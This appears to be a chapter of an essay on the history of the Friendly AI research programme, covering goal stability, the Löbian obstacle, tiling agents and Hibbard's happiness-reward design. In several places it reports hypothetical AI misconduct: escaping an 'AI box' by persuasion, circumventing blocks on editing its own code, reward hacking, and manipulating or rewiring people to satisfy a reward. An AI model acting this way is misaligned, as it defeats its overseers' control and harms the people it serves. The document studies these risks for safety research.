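The 2010 paper rejects the idea of building an AI first and then adding an "extra conscience module" to stop it from doing wrong. Yudkowsky had already given the main reason in 2001, when he argued that such safeguards matter only after the AI has started to want the wrong things, and that by then "you've already lost". An AI that rewrites its own code would keep only the features it would put back if somebody deleted them.

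Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the alternative with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. An AI with good goals should protect them for the same reason. The same tendency made the car-painting AI dangerous, but here it works in people's favour. Designers therefore need to give the AI good goals before it is able to defend whatever goals it has.

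Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI should help its programmers build some safeguards, since even a well-designed machine could go wrong if radiation changed a bit in its memory. But he opposed relying on safeguards to hold back an AI with conflicting goals. His objection is less convincing for a weak AI, which may be unable to remove a safeguard, and he himself designed an external shutdown for that case.

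The 2010 paper also suggests that stating the problem technically might let researchers guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even if they can't guarantee what will happen. For example, nobody could have proved in advance that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but a programmer who inspected Deep Blue could see that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones.

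Friendly AI researchers wanted a guarantee as strong as a proof because a self-improving AI might make a million successive changes to its code. If each change had an independent one in a million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. The AI could replace a tactic that failed, but it would have no reason to repair corrupted goals.

Deep Blue makes the task look easier than it has turned out to be. Its programmers wrote the search procedure and could read it, but nobody can yet do the same with whatever goals a large neural network picks up in training.

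### Three problems in place of one design

By 2004 Yudkowsky was writing less about components and more about what a solution would have to achieve. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided Friendly AI into three tasks and said how hard he thought each one was:

1. Keep a well-specified goal the same while the AI modifies itself. He considered this "relatively straightforward" in theory.
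2. Choose something good for the AI to do. He put this in the middle.
3. Find a framework for the goal that does not automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. He called this "the hard part".

He called the unchanging goal an "abstract invariant", using the mathematical term for something that stays the same while everything around it changes. Keeping the goal unchanged is not enough, because if the goal is a bad one, its stability makes the resulting disaster permanent. Suppose people press a button to reward an AI whenever it pleases them, and the AI's goal is to get as much reward as possible. It might keep that goal through every change to its code and then fill the solar system with computer memory to store an ever larger number for its total reward.

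Yudkowsky warned readers against spending their time arguing about what the AI should do. He compared people who do this to would-be revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions for their new government. The subject attracts attention because it is easy to discuss, just as it is easier to explain why you want to fly to London than how a Boeing 747 works. Unless somebody solved the technical problems, the designer's intentions would make no difference to the result.

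Yet most of his text is about what the AI should do. He proposed that it follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He admitted he wrote about this partly because he felt obliged to make his plans public. A reader who accepted his warning and turned to the other two tasks would have found only a few paragraphs about them.

His estimates of difficulty were also unreliable. The institute's researchers later ran into an obstacle in mathematical logic when they tried to prove that a self-modifying program would keep its goals, the task he had called relatively straightforward.

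### Two ways to fail

In his chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky also distinguished philosophical failure from technical failure. Philosophical failure means choosing the wrong target. For example, a programmer who believes that communism would make everyone happy might build an AI that successfully imposes it, only to find that people are miserable. Technical failure means that the AI does not do what its programmer meant, whether or not the programmer meant well.

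He illustrated technical failure with an old story about the US Army, which he warned might be untrue. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well on photographs they had kept back for testing, but it was useless when the army tried it. All the photographs with tanks showed cloudy days and all those without tanks showed sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

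This made part of the danger much easier for engineers to recognise. They already knew that a system can pass its tests and fail in use, and they could study such failures without having an opinion about superintelligence. However, Yudkowsky did not turn the story into a programme of experiments, and he noted that almost no technical literature existed on the risk of global catastrophe from AI.

People could also disagree about whether a given proposal was an example of technical failure. The chapter used Hibbard's work on intelligent machines as one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky, in a draft he had circulated, had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to get more reward, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard was right that the two are different, but his objection does not show that an AI trained on rewards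 would behave well in a new situation, which was Yudkowsky's concern. In 2006 neither of them had an experiment that could settle the question.

### What an outsider could have started on

In 2001 a programmer could have built at least one device from *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky suggested an "improvements counter" for any program that improves itself. For example, if a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day made 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter would alert the programmers, save the program's work and shut it down. The counter would have to check the total after every improvement, because a fast computer could do a great deal in an hour.

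A student could have written such a counter and tested it on imaginary improvements, so building one would have met the definition of a tractable problem. But Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a small number of very large improvements, and no program in 2001 was improving itself fast enough to need one. The tests could have shown that the counter worked as an alarm, but not whether it would make anyone safer.

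She would have had more trouble with the main design. Yudkowsky thought that programmers could add the basic method for correcting goals to any existing AI with explicitly stated goals, but *What is Friendly AI?* said the institute knew of only one project advanced enough to begin "the first baby steps toward Friendliness". Nobody could test the more ambitious parts of the design, because they required an AI that could understand its own construction and notice mistakes in its programmers' moral reasoning, and no such AI existed.

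Yudkowsky did know of a tractable question about a catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some of them later wrote a paper with calculations showing it could not. He was disturbed that nobody had done anything similar for Eurisko, a program by computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules. He had a point about the difference in attitude, but the physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the result, and nobody had comparable equations for how fast a program could improve itself.

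A mathematician who read *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004 would have had a clearer idea of what to look for, but she would have had to invent a model of a self-modifying program before she could prove anything about it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did not work for the institute, had described such a model in 2003. His "Gödel machine" is a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. This suggests that someone with the right training could already work on part of the problem, but Yudkowsky had not told his readers how to begin. The framework that he called the hard part still had no mathematical statement.

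The 2010 paper was the first of the four texts to give a specialist a clear starting point. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended simplified models, including Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and Gary Drescher's work on decision rules that a program would have no reason to abandon when it rewrote itself. They suggested extending such models step by step to less idealised situations. A graduate student could have dropped one of Schmidhuber's assumptions and tested whether his proof still worked, and other mathematicians could have checked her answer.

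That is barely enough to call this part of the problem tractable. The authors covered it in a few sentences and did not say which assumptions mattered most. The student could have known her theorem was true without knowing whether it brought anyone closer to a safe AI.

The paper also proposed work for other fields. Neuroscientists could study whether a human brain can be copied in software, perhaps using people whose motives were already known. Economists and computer security experts could model how AI might develop. Other researchers could look for better ways to combine experts' forecasts, which are easy to test because forecasters can count how often they were right. But the forecasting research would have gone ahead without any interest in Friendly AI, so its success would be little evidence of whether the institute had posed a good problem.

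### What the institute produced

The institute's mission changed along with the texts. In 2000, the whole mission was to build AI more intelligent than people. In 2007, according to the timeline, it became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2010, the institute put the theory of safe AI first and added the aim of creating a research community. In 2013, the mission became ensuring that AI more intelligent than people has a positive effect, and it mentioned building such AI only "as necessary".

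The early research output was small. In July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI and tried to persuade someone to let it out. He succeeded both times. Because he kept the conversations secret, others could repeat the game but could not study how he had won. In 2008 the institute helped start OpenCog, a project to build general AI under its director of research, Ben Goertzel. In 2009 it launched a website that let visitors build their own forecasts of future technology.

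More technical papers followed. Yudkowsky wrote at length about decision theory in 2010, and in 2011 Peter de Blanc studied what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes. But much of the institute's effort went elsewhere. Yudkowsky spent years writing essays about how to think more clearly, and from 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology. It did not hold its first workshop on logic, probability and self-reference until November 2012, more than 12 years after its founding. It sold the conference that December and took the name MIRI in January 2013.

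### Karnofsky's criticism and the lists of open problems

Some of the institute's supporters wanted more usable results. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's major supporters, asked for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to judge their value so far in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell, replied that this difficulty was what troubled him. Yudkowsky had sketched a simple tripwire, the improvements counter, in 2001, so Tallinn was still asking for the same kind of tool ten years later.

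Karnofsky (2012) published a much broader criticism, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on 11 May 2012. He said that the institute's case for its own importance was wrong and badly argued, and that its work might even increase the danger. He also doubted that it had the right staff and organisation. He objected that it had neglected the difference between an AI that acts on its own and a "tool" such as Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person.

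In a comment that Karnofsky printed at the start of his post, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. This suggests that an interested outsider would have had trouble finding out exactly what the institute thought and why, though it doesn't show that Karnofsky was right about the danger.

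Muehlhauser had posted an informal survey of open problems around the start of 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. But Yudkowsky had still not written his own list in October 2013. By then, according to the conversation Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded, the mathematician Paul Christiano was already developing an idea from the November 2012 workshop. The institute published its formal technical research agenda at the end of 2014.

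The Friendly AI effort therefore survived for more than 11 years before the institute's director published an informal list of open problems, and for more than 14 years before the institute published a formal agenda. Lists of tractable problems cannot explain how it lasted that long. Its donors and community of readers are more likely explanations. But the survival of a small institute doesn't show whether a research field could have grown around it without such problems.

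## Goal stability as a problem in mathematical logic

A system has goal stability if it keeps its original goals when it rewrites its own code. In 2004, Yudkowsky called this the easiest of his three tasks. By 2013, he and a colleague could say precisely why the obvious way to guarantee it fails. The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955 to answer a question unrelated to machines.

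### Why a machine would protect its goals

The work started from the informal argument that an AI with good goals would protect them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that this holds only if the AI correctly predicts what each change will do to it. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an AI about to install faster planning software can't know every plan the software will produce. If it could, it would have little reason to install the software.

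In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One such drive is for the AI to preserve its own goals.

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a ten-minute conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. An AI that inspects its own design has a reason to remove flaws like this, and Omohundro thought it would end up acting as if it had a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. It would then guard that function, because changing it would redirect everything the AI does afterwards. For example, a malicious suggestion might turn an AI that loves books into one that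 burns them, a terrible result by the original AI's standards.

Omohundro thought it was hopeless to forbid such systems to change themselves. If programmers blocked an AI's access to its own code, it would try to get around the barrier. If they gave it a revulsion at editing itself, it might build a second machine to do the work.

He also allowed three exceptions to the rule that an AI will keep its utility function:

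- The function might reward the AI for having a different function.
- The function might take up so much memory that the AI deletes parts it never expects to use.
- The AI might gain from changing its goals in a conflict. It could add a desire for revenge and show its rival the new code, so that the rival believes its threats.

Omohundro considered the first two unlikely and credited the third to Carl Shulman. The third may be more common than it sounds, since an AI that expects blackmail would often be better off if it could not give in.

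Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to try to keep its goals, but he didn't show that it would succeed. An AI that compares predicted outcomes and picks the best one would behave roughly as he described, but it is less clear that a neural network would, because nobody has written down the network's goals.

### A program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof

Requiring a proof before every change is a strict way to meet the condition in the Gandhi argument. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a program that does this. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own starting code, what is known about its environment, and what counts as success. One axiom might be that total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain signal arrives.

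The proof searcher looks for replacement code together with a proof that switching to it now will yield a higher expected reward than leaving the program alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which can overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

This rule prevents hasty changes because the proof must account for the better replacements the machine could still find later if it kept its current program. A quick fix that would prevent a much better one later therefore fails the test. Schmidhuber proved that any change the machine makes is the best one available to it, given its axioms and its resources.

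The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this and wrote that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems too generous to his machine, because programmers improve software every day by testing it and almost never prove anything.

The most useful change might be a faster proof searcher. The logical difficulty arises because the machine would have to prove, before installing one, that it could rely on whatever the new searcher proved.

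### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied the difficulty in a simplified setting. The paper called an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which would approve a third, and so on, like a tile repeated across a floor. The draft was about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians. Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at the institute's November 2012 workshop.

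Imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It may open a valve only after it has proved that doing so is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. Logicians say that T proves a statement if the statement follows from these axioms by these rules. The AI now designs a successor that obeys the same rule and uses the same T, but finds proofs a thousand times faster. Switching on the successor is also an action, so the AI must first prove in T that this is safe. The natural proof has three steps:

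1. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. If T proves that opening a valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So every valve that the successor opens is safe to open.

The AI can check the first step by reading the successor's code. It has to prove the second step inside T, and Löb's theorem rules this out in almost every case, even though anyone who believes the axioms of T also believes what follows from them. The theorem applies to any consistent theory (one that never proves a contradiction) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a theory T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that it already proves.

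The reason is a paradox similar to the liar paradox. Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves, so we can write the sentence S: "If T proves S, then opening valve 7 is safe."

Suppose T proves S. A proof is a finite list of steps that anyone can check, so T also proves that T proves S. From these two results, T proves that opening valve 7 is safe. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves that if T proves S, then T proves that opening valve 7 is safe.

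We now add the second step of the AI's argument to T as an axiom: if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening it is safe. Together with the previous result, this implies "if T proves S, then opening valve 7 is safe", which is S itself. So T proves S and therefore, as the last paragraph showed, also proves that opening valve 7 is safe.

The proof uses no information about valve 7, so the same steps would also prove that opening it causes an explosion, or that 0 equals 1. A theory with a general axiom that all its own proofs are correct would therefore prove everything, and an AI that used it would open any valve, whether or not it was safe.

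The AI can still use the second step for valves that it has already proved safe. But then it would have to do all the successor's work in advance, so building a faster successor would be pointless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which holds that a good solution must work even if the first agent can't predict what the second will do.

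This was a reversal for Yudkowsky, who had called the problem "relatively straightforward". In 2004 he even warned that a careless programmer might wipe out humanity by using proof-based self-improvement to preserve a badly chosen goal. He evidently thought that people might learn to keep a goal fixed before they knew which goal to fix. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography, later described his main concern as the obstacles to Friendly AI and gave the example of a theory of agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their code. He may still have been right that this is the easiest of the three tasks.

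### Counting down from T3

A theory can't prove that all its own theorems are true, but a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one. Let T1 be a theory of ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the plant. T2 is T1 plus the axiom that whatever T1 proves is true, and T3 is T2 plus the axiom that whatever T2 proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because each added axiom applies only to the theory below.

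| Agent's theory | Extra axiom | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | Whatever T2 proves is true | One that uses T2 |
| T2 | Whatever T1 proves is true | One that uses T1 |
| T1 | None | None that uses T1 or anything stronger |

An AI that starts with T3 can therefore build a successor with T2, which can build one with T1. After these two handovers, the last AI can't approve even an exact copy of itself. To make the million changes that the institute had in mind in 2010, an AI would have to start with theory number 1,000,001.

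A theory that justifies trust in every numbered theory would not solve the problem either. An agent using it would have to give its successor a theory with a specific number, perhaps a billion, and the number would fall with each successor after that.

Each new AI also has a weaker theory than its predecessor. For example, T2 proves that T1 is consistent, which T1 can't prove about itself. A series of machines meant to become more capable would therefore become less capable in this respect. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods for avoiding the obstacle, but conceded that these only partly addressed the puzzle of how a rational agent can trust itself.

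An AI can also trust its future versions too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a failure called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself, but it may leave the job only if it can prove that the button will get pressed.

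If the AI trusts all of its successors' proofs, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. The AI concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely do nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. A deadline removes the problem because the version on the last day has no successor to rely on. But many things people would want from an AI, such as never causing a disaster, have no deadline.

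A solution therefore has to meet a more exact requirement than any in the story about Gandhi, allowing enough trust for an AI to make obviously safe changes but not so much that it can put off its work forever.

### Who took the problem up

At least one outsider responded quickly. By the end of 2013, Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, had written a paper on the problem. He proposed that agents reason about which statements they are entitled to assert rather than which are true.

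Bárász, Christiano, Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and others also found a more encouraging use for Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem keeps them from getting stuck waiting for each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can therefore prove "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that they both cooperate, so they do. Later work extended this result to programs with limited memory and speed.

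The Future of Life Institute put the question to a wider audience in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which it wrote partly for potential grant applicants. The survey listed the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox alongside questions about jobs, privacy and weapons. The institute also asked whether the Gandhi argument is true in general, and suggested studying whether children keep their values as their mental abilities grow.

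The survey also described a threat to stable goals that is unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls do not exist. Nobody has tampered with its goal, and all its proofs may be correct, but the goal no longer refers to anything.

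### From proofs to probabilities

In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem is about proof and does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent only has to claim that its successor's conclusions are probably true, not that they are all true.

Ordinary probability theory is not much help here, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI addressed this with logical induction, a method in which a program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, the program might give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, then revise this once it has had time to calculate the digit.

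The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who buys a statement priced at 10 cents gets a dollar if it turns out to be true. The program sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern of errors that such a trader could notice must therefore disappear over time, because the trader could otherwise keep profiting from it. The program also comes to treat its later probabilities as more accurate than its current ones. This is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proofs, and the online lecture *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* lists logical induction among the proposed ways around that obstacle.

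Logical induction is probably the most impressive result in this line of work. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the self-trust it provides covers beliefs, not decisions. "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", a 2018 forum post, discusses the difficulty of combining logical induction with tiling agents.

By then the institute's researchers saw goal stability as part of a larger subject. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional theories treat an agent as if it stood outside the world and acted on it, like a person playing a video game. A real AI is part of the world it is trying to predict, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical object.

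Demski later returned to the original question. *Understanding Trust*, which he co-wrote, defines trust as one agent not wanting to modify another when given the chance. The definition covers an AI and its successor, a person deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI that lets people change it.

Demski and colleagues began with the rule an agent uses to make decisions, because an agent may want to rewrite this rule even if its goals never change. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows the usual theories will refuse, and before the toss it would want to rewrite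 itself to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, doesn't need this rewrite because it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

The researchers proved that an agent using one version of this theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as rewards depend on how agents behave and not on how they think. They didn't find this result very satisfying, because in this version the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

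In the more realistic version, the agent makes one choice at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is 80 percent sure that it pressed red the first time, green is worth $2 on average and red is worth $4, so it presses red and can't get the $10. The second theorem has to assume that such failures don't happen. The three researchers called that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and tried to replace it with narrower ones.

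They described their results as mathematical sketches and wrote that such theorems had "a long way to go" before anyone could draw much practical advice from them. There is no sign that any company had used such a theorem on a real AI system by October 2026.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

Critics doubted from the start that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. One objection was that it might be as harmless as a limit in program analysis, the branch of computer science that proves facts about software. No method can answer every question about what programs will do, yet engineers prove useful facts about particular programs all the time, because the impossible cases rarely come up. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked mathematically to give a strong guarantee against crashes.

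This is a fair point about software in general, but it doesn't fully apply to a self-modifying AI. The people who checked seL4 relied on their own judgement that their proof methods were sound. They didn't need seL4 to approve a successor that would write its own proofs.

Other critics proposed that an AI should accept a change only with a proof that the change was safe. Defenders replied that the institute had started from this rule. The obstacle appears when the change is a new system that will accept further changes by the same rule.

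Another dispute was over whether proofs are needed at all. A human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself many times by being careful, without solving the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Defenders of the proof-based approach answered that if it made a billion changes by ordinary judgement, it would either end up with very different values or lose confidence and stop. This reply assumes a very large number of changes and nobody able to correct mistakes. An AI that made a few hundred changes, with people testing each one, could manage with much less certainty.

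When Demski appealed for help with tiling in *Seeking Collaborators* in November 2024, a sympathetic commenter suggested a compromise in which researchers would assume that the AI's basic learning method stays fixed and only what it learns can change. The AI could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to show that it would keep the properties people wanted. But the guarantee would not cover an AI that could redesign its own learning method, which was the case that had originally worried Yudkowsky.

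The critics have the stronger argument about current AI. Companies train their neural networks further and then test them. Neither the companies nor the networks try to prove that a new version has the same goals as the old one, so an obstacle to such proofs is a minor concern. But the original worry is still as serious as before, because tests can miss a change in goals that a proof would have ruled out.

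### A long-lived problem with few people working on it

Work on goal stability does best on the test for questions, because it has kept to one question more closely than most AI safety research. Demski and colleagues began from a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set out in a paper 12 years earlier, and they cited that paper for the obstacle they were trying to avoid.

It also passes the test for publications, though not by much. *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists posts from 2013, 2014, 2015, 2018, 2023 and 2024. Yudkowsky's post from June 2013 received 259 comments, while two technical posts from 2018 received eight between them. Yudkowsky's fame and the difficulty of the later mathematics may explain part of the drop.

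The problem had mixed success in attracting researchers. Fallenstein, Soares, Garrabrant and Demski all did important work on it after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, and the research continued after Yudkowsky turned to other things. But all four worked at MIRI, and Weaver is unusual among academic mathematicians in having worked on it. Funding is the weakest point, because the research is not secure if it depends on one person finding a new funder. In August 2024, after the institute had changed its strategy, Demski published a post called "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding".

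This research programme has lasted, but it is too small to be called a field without exaggeration. That counts against the claim that a tractable problem is enough to produce a field. Goal stability was tractable by 2013, since Weaver could start from the published paper and other mathematicians could check his proofs. A defender of the claim could reply that the mathematicians could measure progress on the theorems but not on the safety of AI, and that a problem should count as tractable only if people can measure both. But much of the technical work on advanced AI would also fail that stricter standard.

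## Value specification: from the smiling-face example to learned preferences

Keeping an AI's goals stable helps only if the goals are good. Value specification is the problem of stating what people want, or having a machine learn it, in a form the machine can act on without disastrously misinterpreting it. Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a solution in 2001, the year Yudkowsky published his first design for Friendly AI. Unlike Yudkowsky, Hibbard wanted governments to require his solution by law.

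### Machines rewarded for happiness

Hibbard began with the weakness of rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics. Every law is ambiguous, and in *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* that human judges wouldn't help much, because the cases would be too complex for them. He thought it safer to choose what a machine finds rewarding.

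In his design, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a far more intelligent machine as its source of reward, so that it learned whatever behaviour made people happy. Predictions of people's future happiness would also count towards the reward.

Hibbard anticipated some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might do better at its goal if unhappy people died, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and helps where she is most needed. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own.

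He doubted that voters would ever ban intelligent machines, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. But he expected them to support a law requiring such machines to love all humans, just as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, then accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would make things safer, and said that no advocate of regulation had yet done so. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that his case depended on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation. That is a good reason to want a rule, but inspectors in 2003 could not have enforced one requiring machines to love everyone, because they had no way to test for it.

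### Tiny smiling faces

In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make people smile might acquire a goal it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Two years later he circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the whole galaxy with them.

Hibbard thought the example contradicted itself, because the machine had to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) added that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person.

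In his reply, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a drawing from a face, since any program can do that by comparing pixels. But he doubted that it would put the two in different categories, because the training examples do not determine whether they belong together.

A black-and-white picture of four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those 16 pictures into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label. Yudkowsky's example used much larger pictures, 256 pixels on each side, and the number of ways that remain for them is far too large to write out. Which way of sorting a machine learns depends on its learning method as well as on the labels.

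He also argued that people use values they have never spelled out when they decide what a word covers. Someone sorting the living from the dead in ancient Greece would never have had to classify a patient on life support who has lost most of her brain, so a machine couldn't learn from that person's answers how to classify such a patient.

Yudkowsky had another objection, which would hold even if the machine identified smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could get more smiles by wiring people's faces into a permanent smile.

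Hibbard (2006), in a second email under the same heading, replied that people agree about most classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus. He had already revised his design along these lines in 2004, so that the machine would never stop learning what happiness looks like. Yudkowsky thought this merely moved the problem, because the machine might now fill space with things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness".

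Hibbard was right that capable machines would learn the ordinary concept. A current language model can easily explain why a microscopic drawing isn't a happy person. But a machine that seeks reward looks for whatever its recogniser scores highest, which may be nothing like the pictures people trained it on. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for such pictures and found images that look like television static to people but that a neural network labelled as robins or cheetahs with more than 99 percent confidence. Their network was much weaker than the recogniser Hibbard had in mind, so the result doesn't refute him, but it does show that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not prevent such errors.

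In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his design had a different fault, because the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the "true error" and said the argument about smiling faces was moot. He credited the point to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and to Daniel Dewey, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, although it is close to Yudkowsky's remark about permanent smiles.

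### Why Hibbard founded no program

By then Hibbard had a new design. He saw that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values, but needs to know human values to be safe. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he tried to solve this problem with two agents. The first only observes, building a model of the world that includes a model of every person, while many separate assistants, all safe and about as intelligent as people, talk with people. The second agent acts, and it judges a possible future by showing it to each modelled person and asking for a rating between 0 and 1.

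The rating has to come from the person as she is now. Suppose the agent could drug Anna so that she would be content with anything. The drugged Anna would rate that future 1, but the present Anna rates it 0.1, so the agent gains almost nothing by drugging her. For the same reason, the agent counts only people who are already alive, so it can't raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. Hibbard also gave extra weight to unhappy people by passing each rating through a curve that flattens as it rises. If the curve is a square root, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 counts about twice as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.9.

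This was far more exact than his 2001 column, and other mathematicians could check his proof that the first agent would only report its model. But it relied on safe assistants with human-level intelligence, which nobody had. The Singularity Institute gave the paper a prize, according to Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, admitted that no practical computer could run the design and wrote that people had largely forgotten the paper.

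No group formed around his work. The publication list of his project at the university's space science centre (SSEC) shows him as the sole author of one paper after another in the 2000s. His technical ideas were about as definite as the institute's, so a lack of such ideas doesn't explain why no group formed.

Hibbard's priorities may be part of the explanation. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he called the political problems of AI harder than the technical ones. He worried more about a machine that served a few rich and powerful people and dominated everyone else than about one that misunderstood human values. He therefore wrote letters to newspapers and called for a political movement, but he admitted he had not been very effective in reaching the wider culture, and a student who agreed with him would have had no movement to join.

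Hibbard and Yudkowsky might have worked together, but they started badly. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, a message from their December 2002 exchange, Yudkowsky (2002) objected even to Hibbard's use of the word "machine". In another message, Hibbard defended himself against the charge that he was asking for too little.

Hibbard had none of the institute's donors or staff, and no discussion site or annual conference like the institute's. The two efforts began at about the same time, with similar fears and comparable technical proposals, so comparing them provides some of the best evidence that organisation mattered more than how the problem was stated. The comparison isn't clean, because Hibbard doesn't seem to have tried to build an organisation. The institute struggled even with its advantages, and Muehlhauser told Hibbard that his own biggest problem was a shortage of good researchers.

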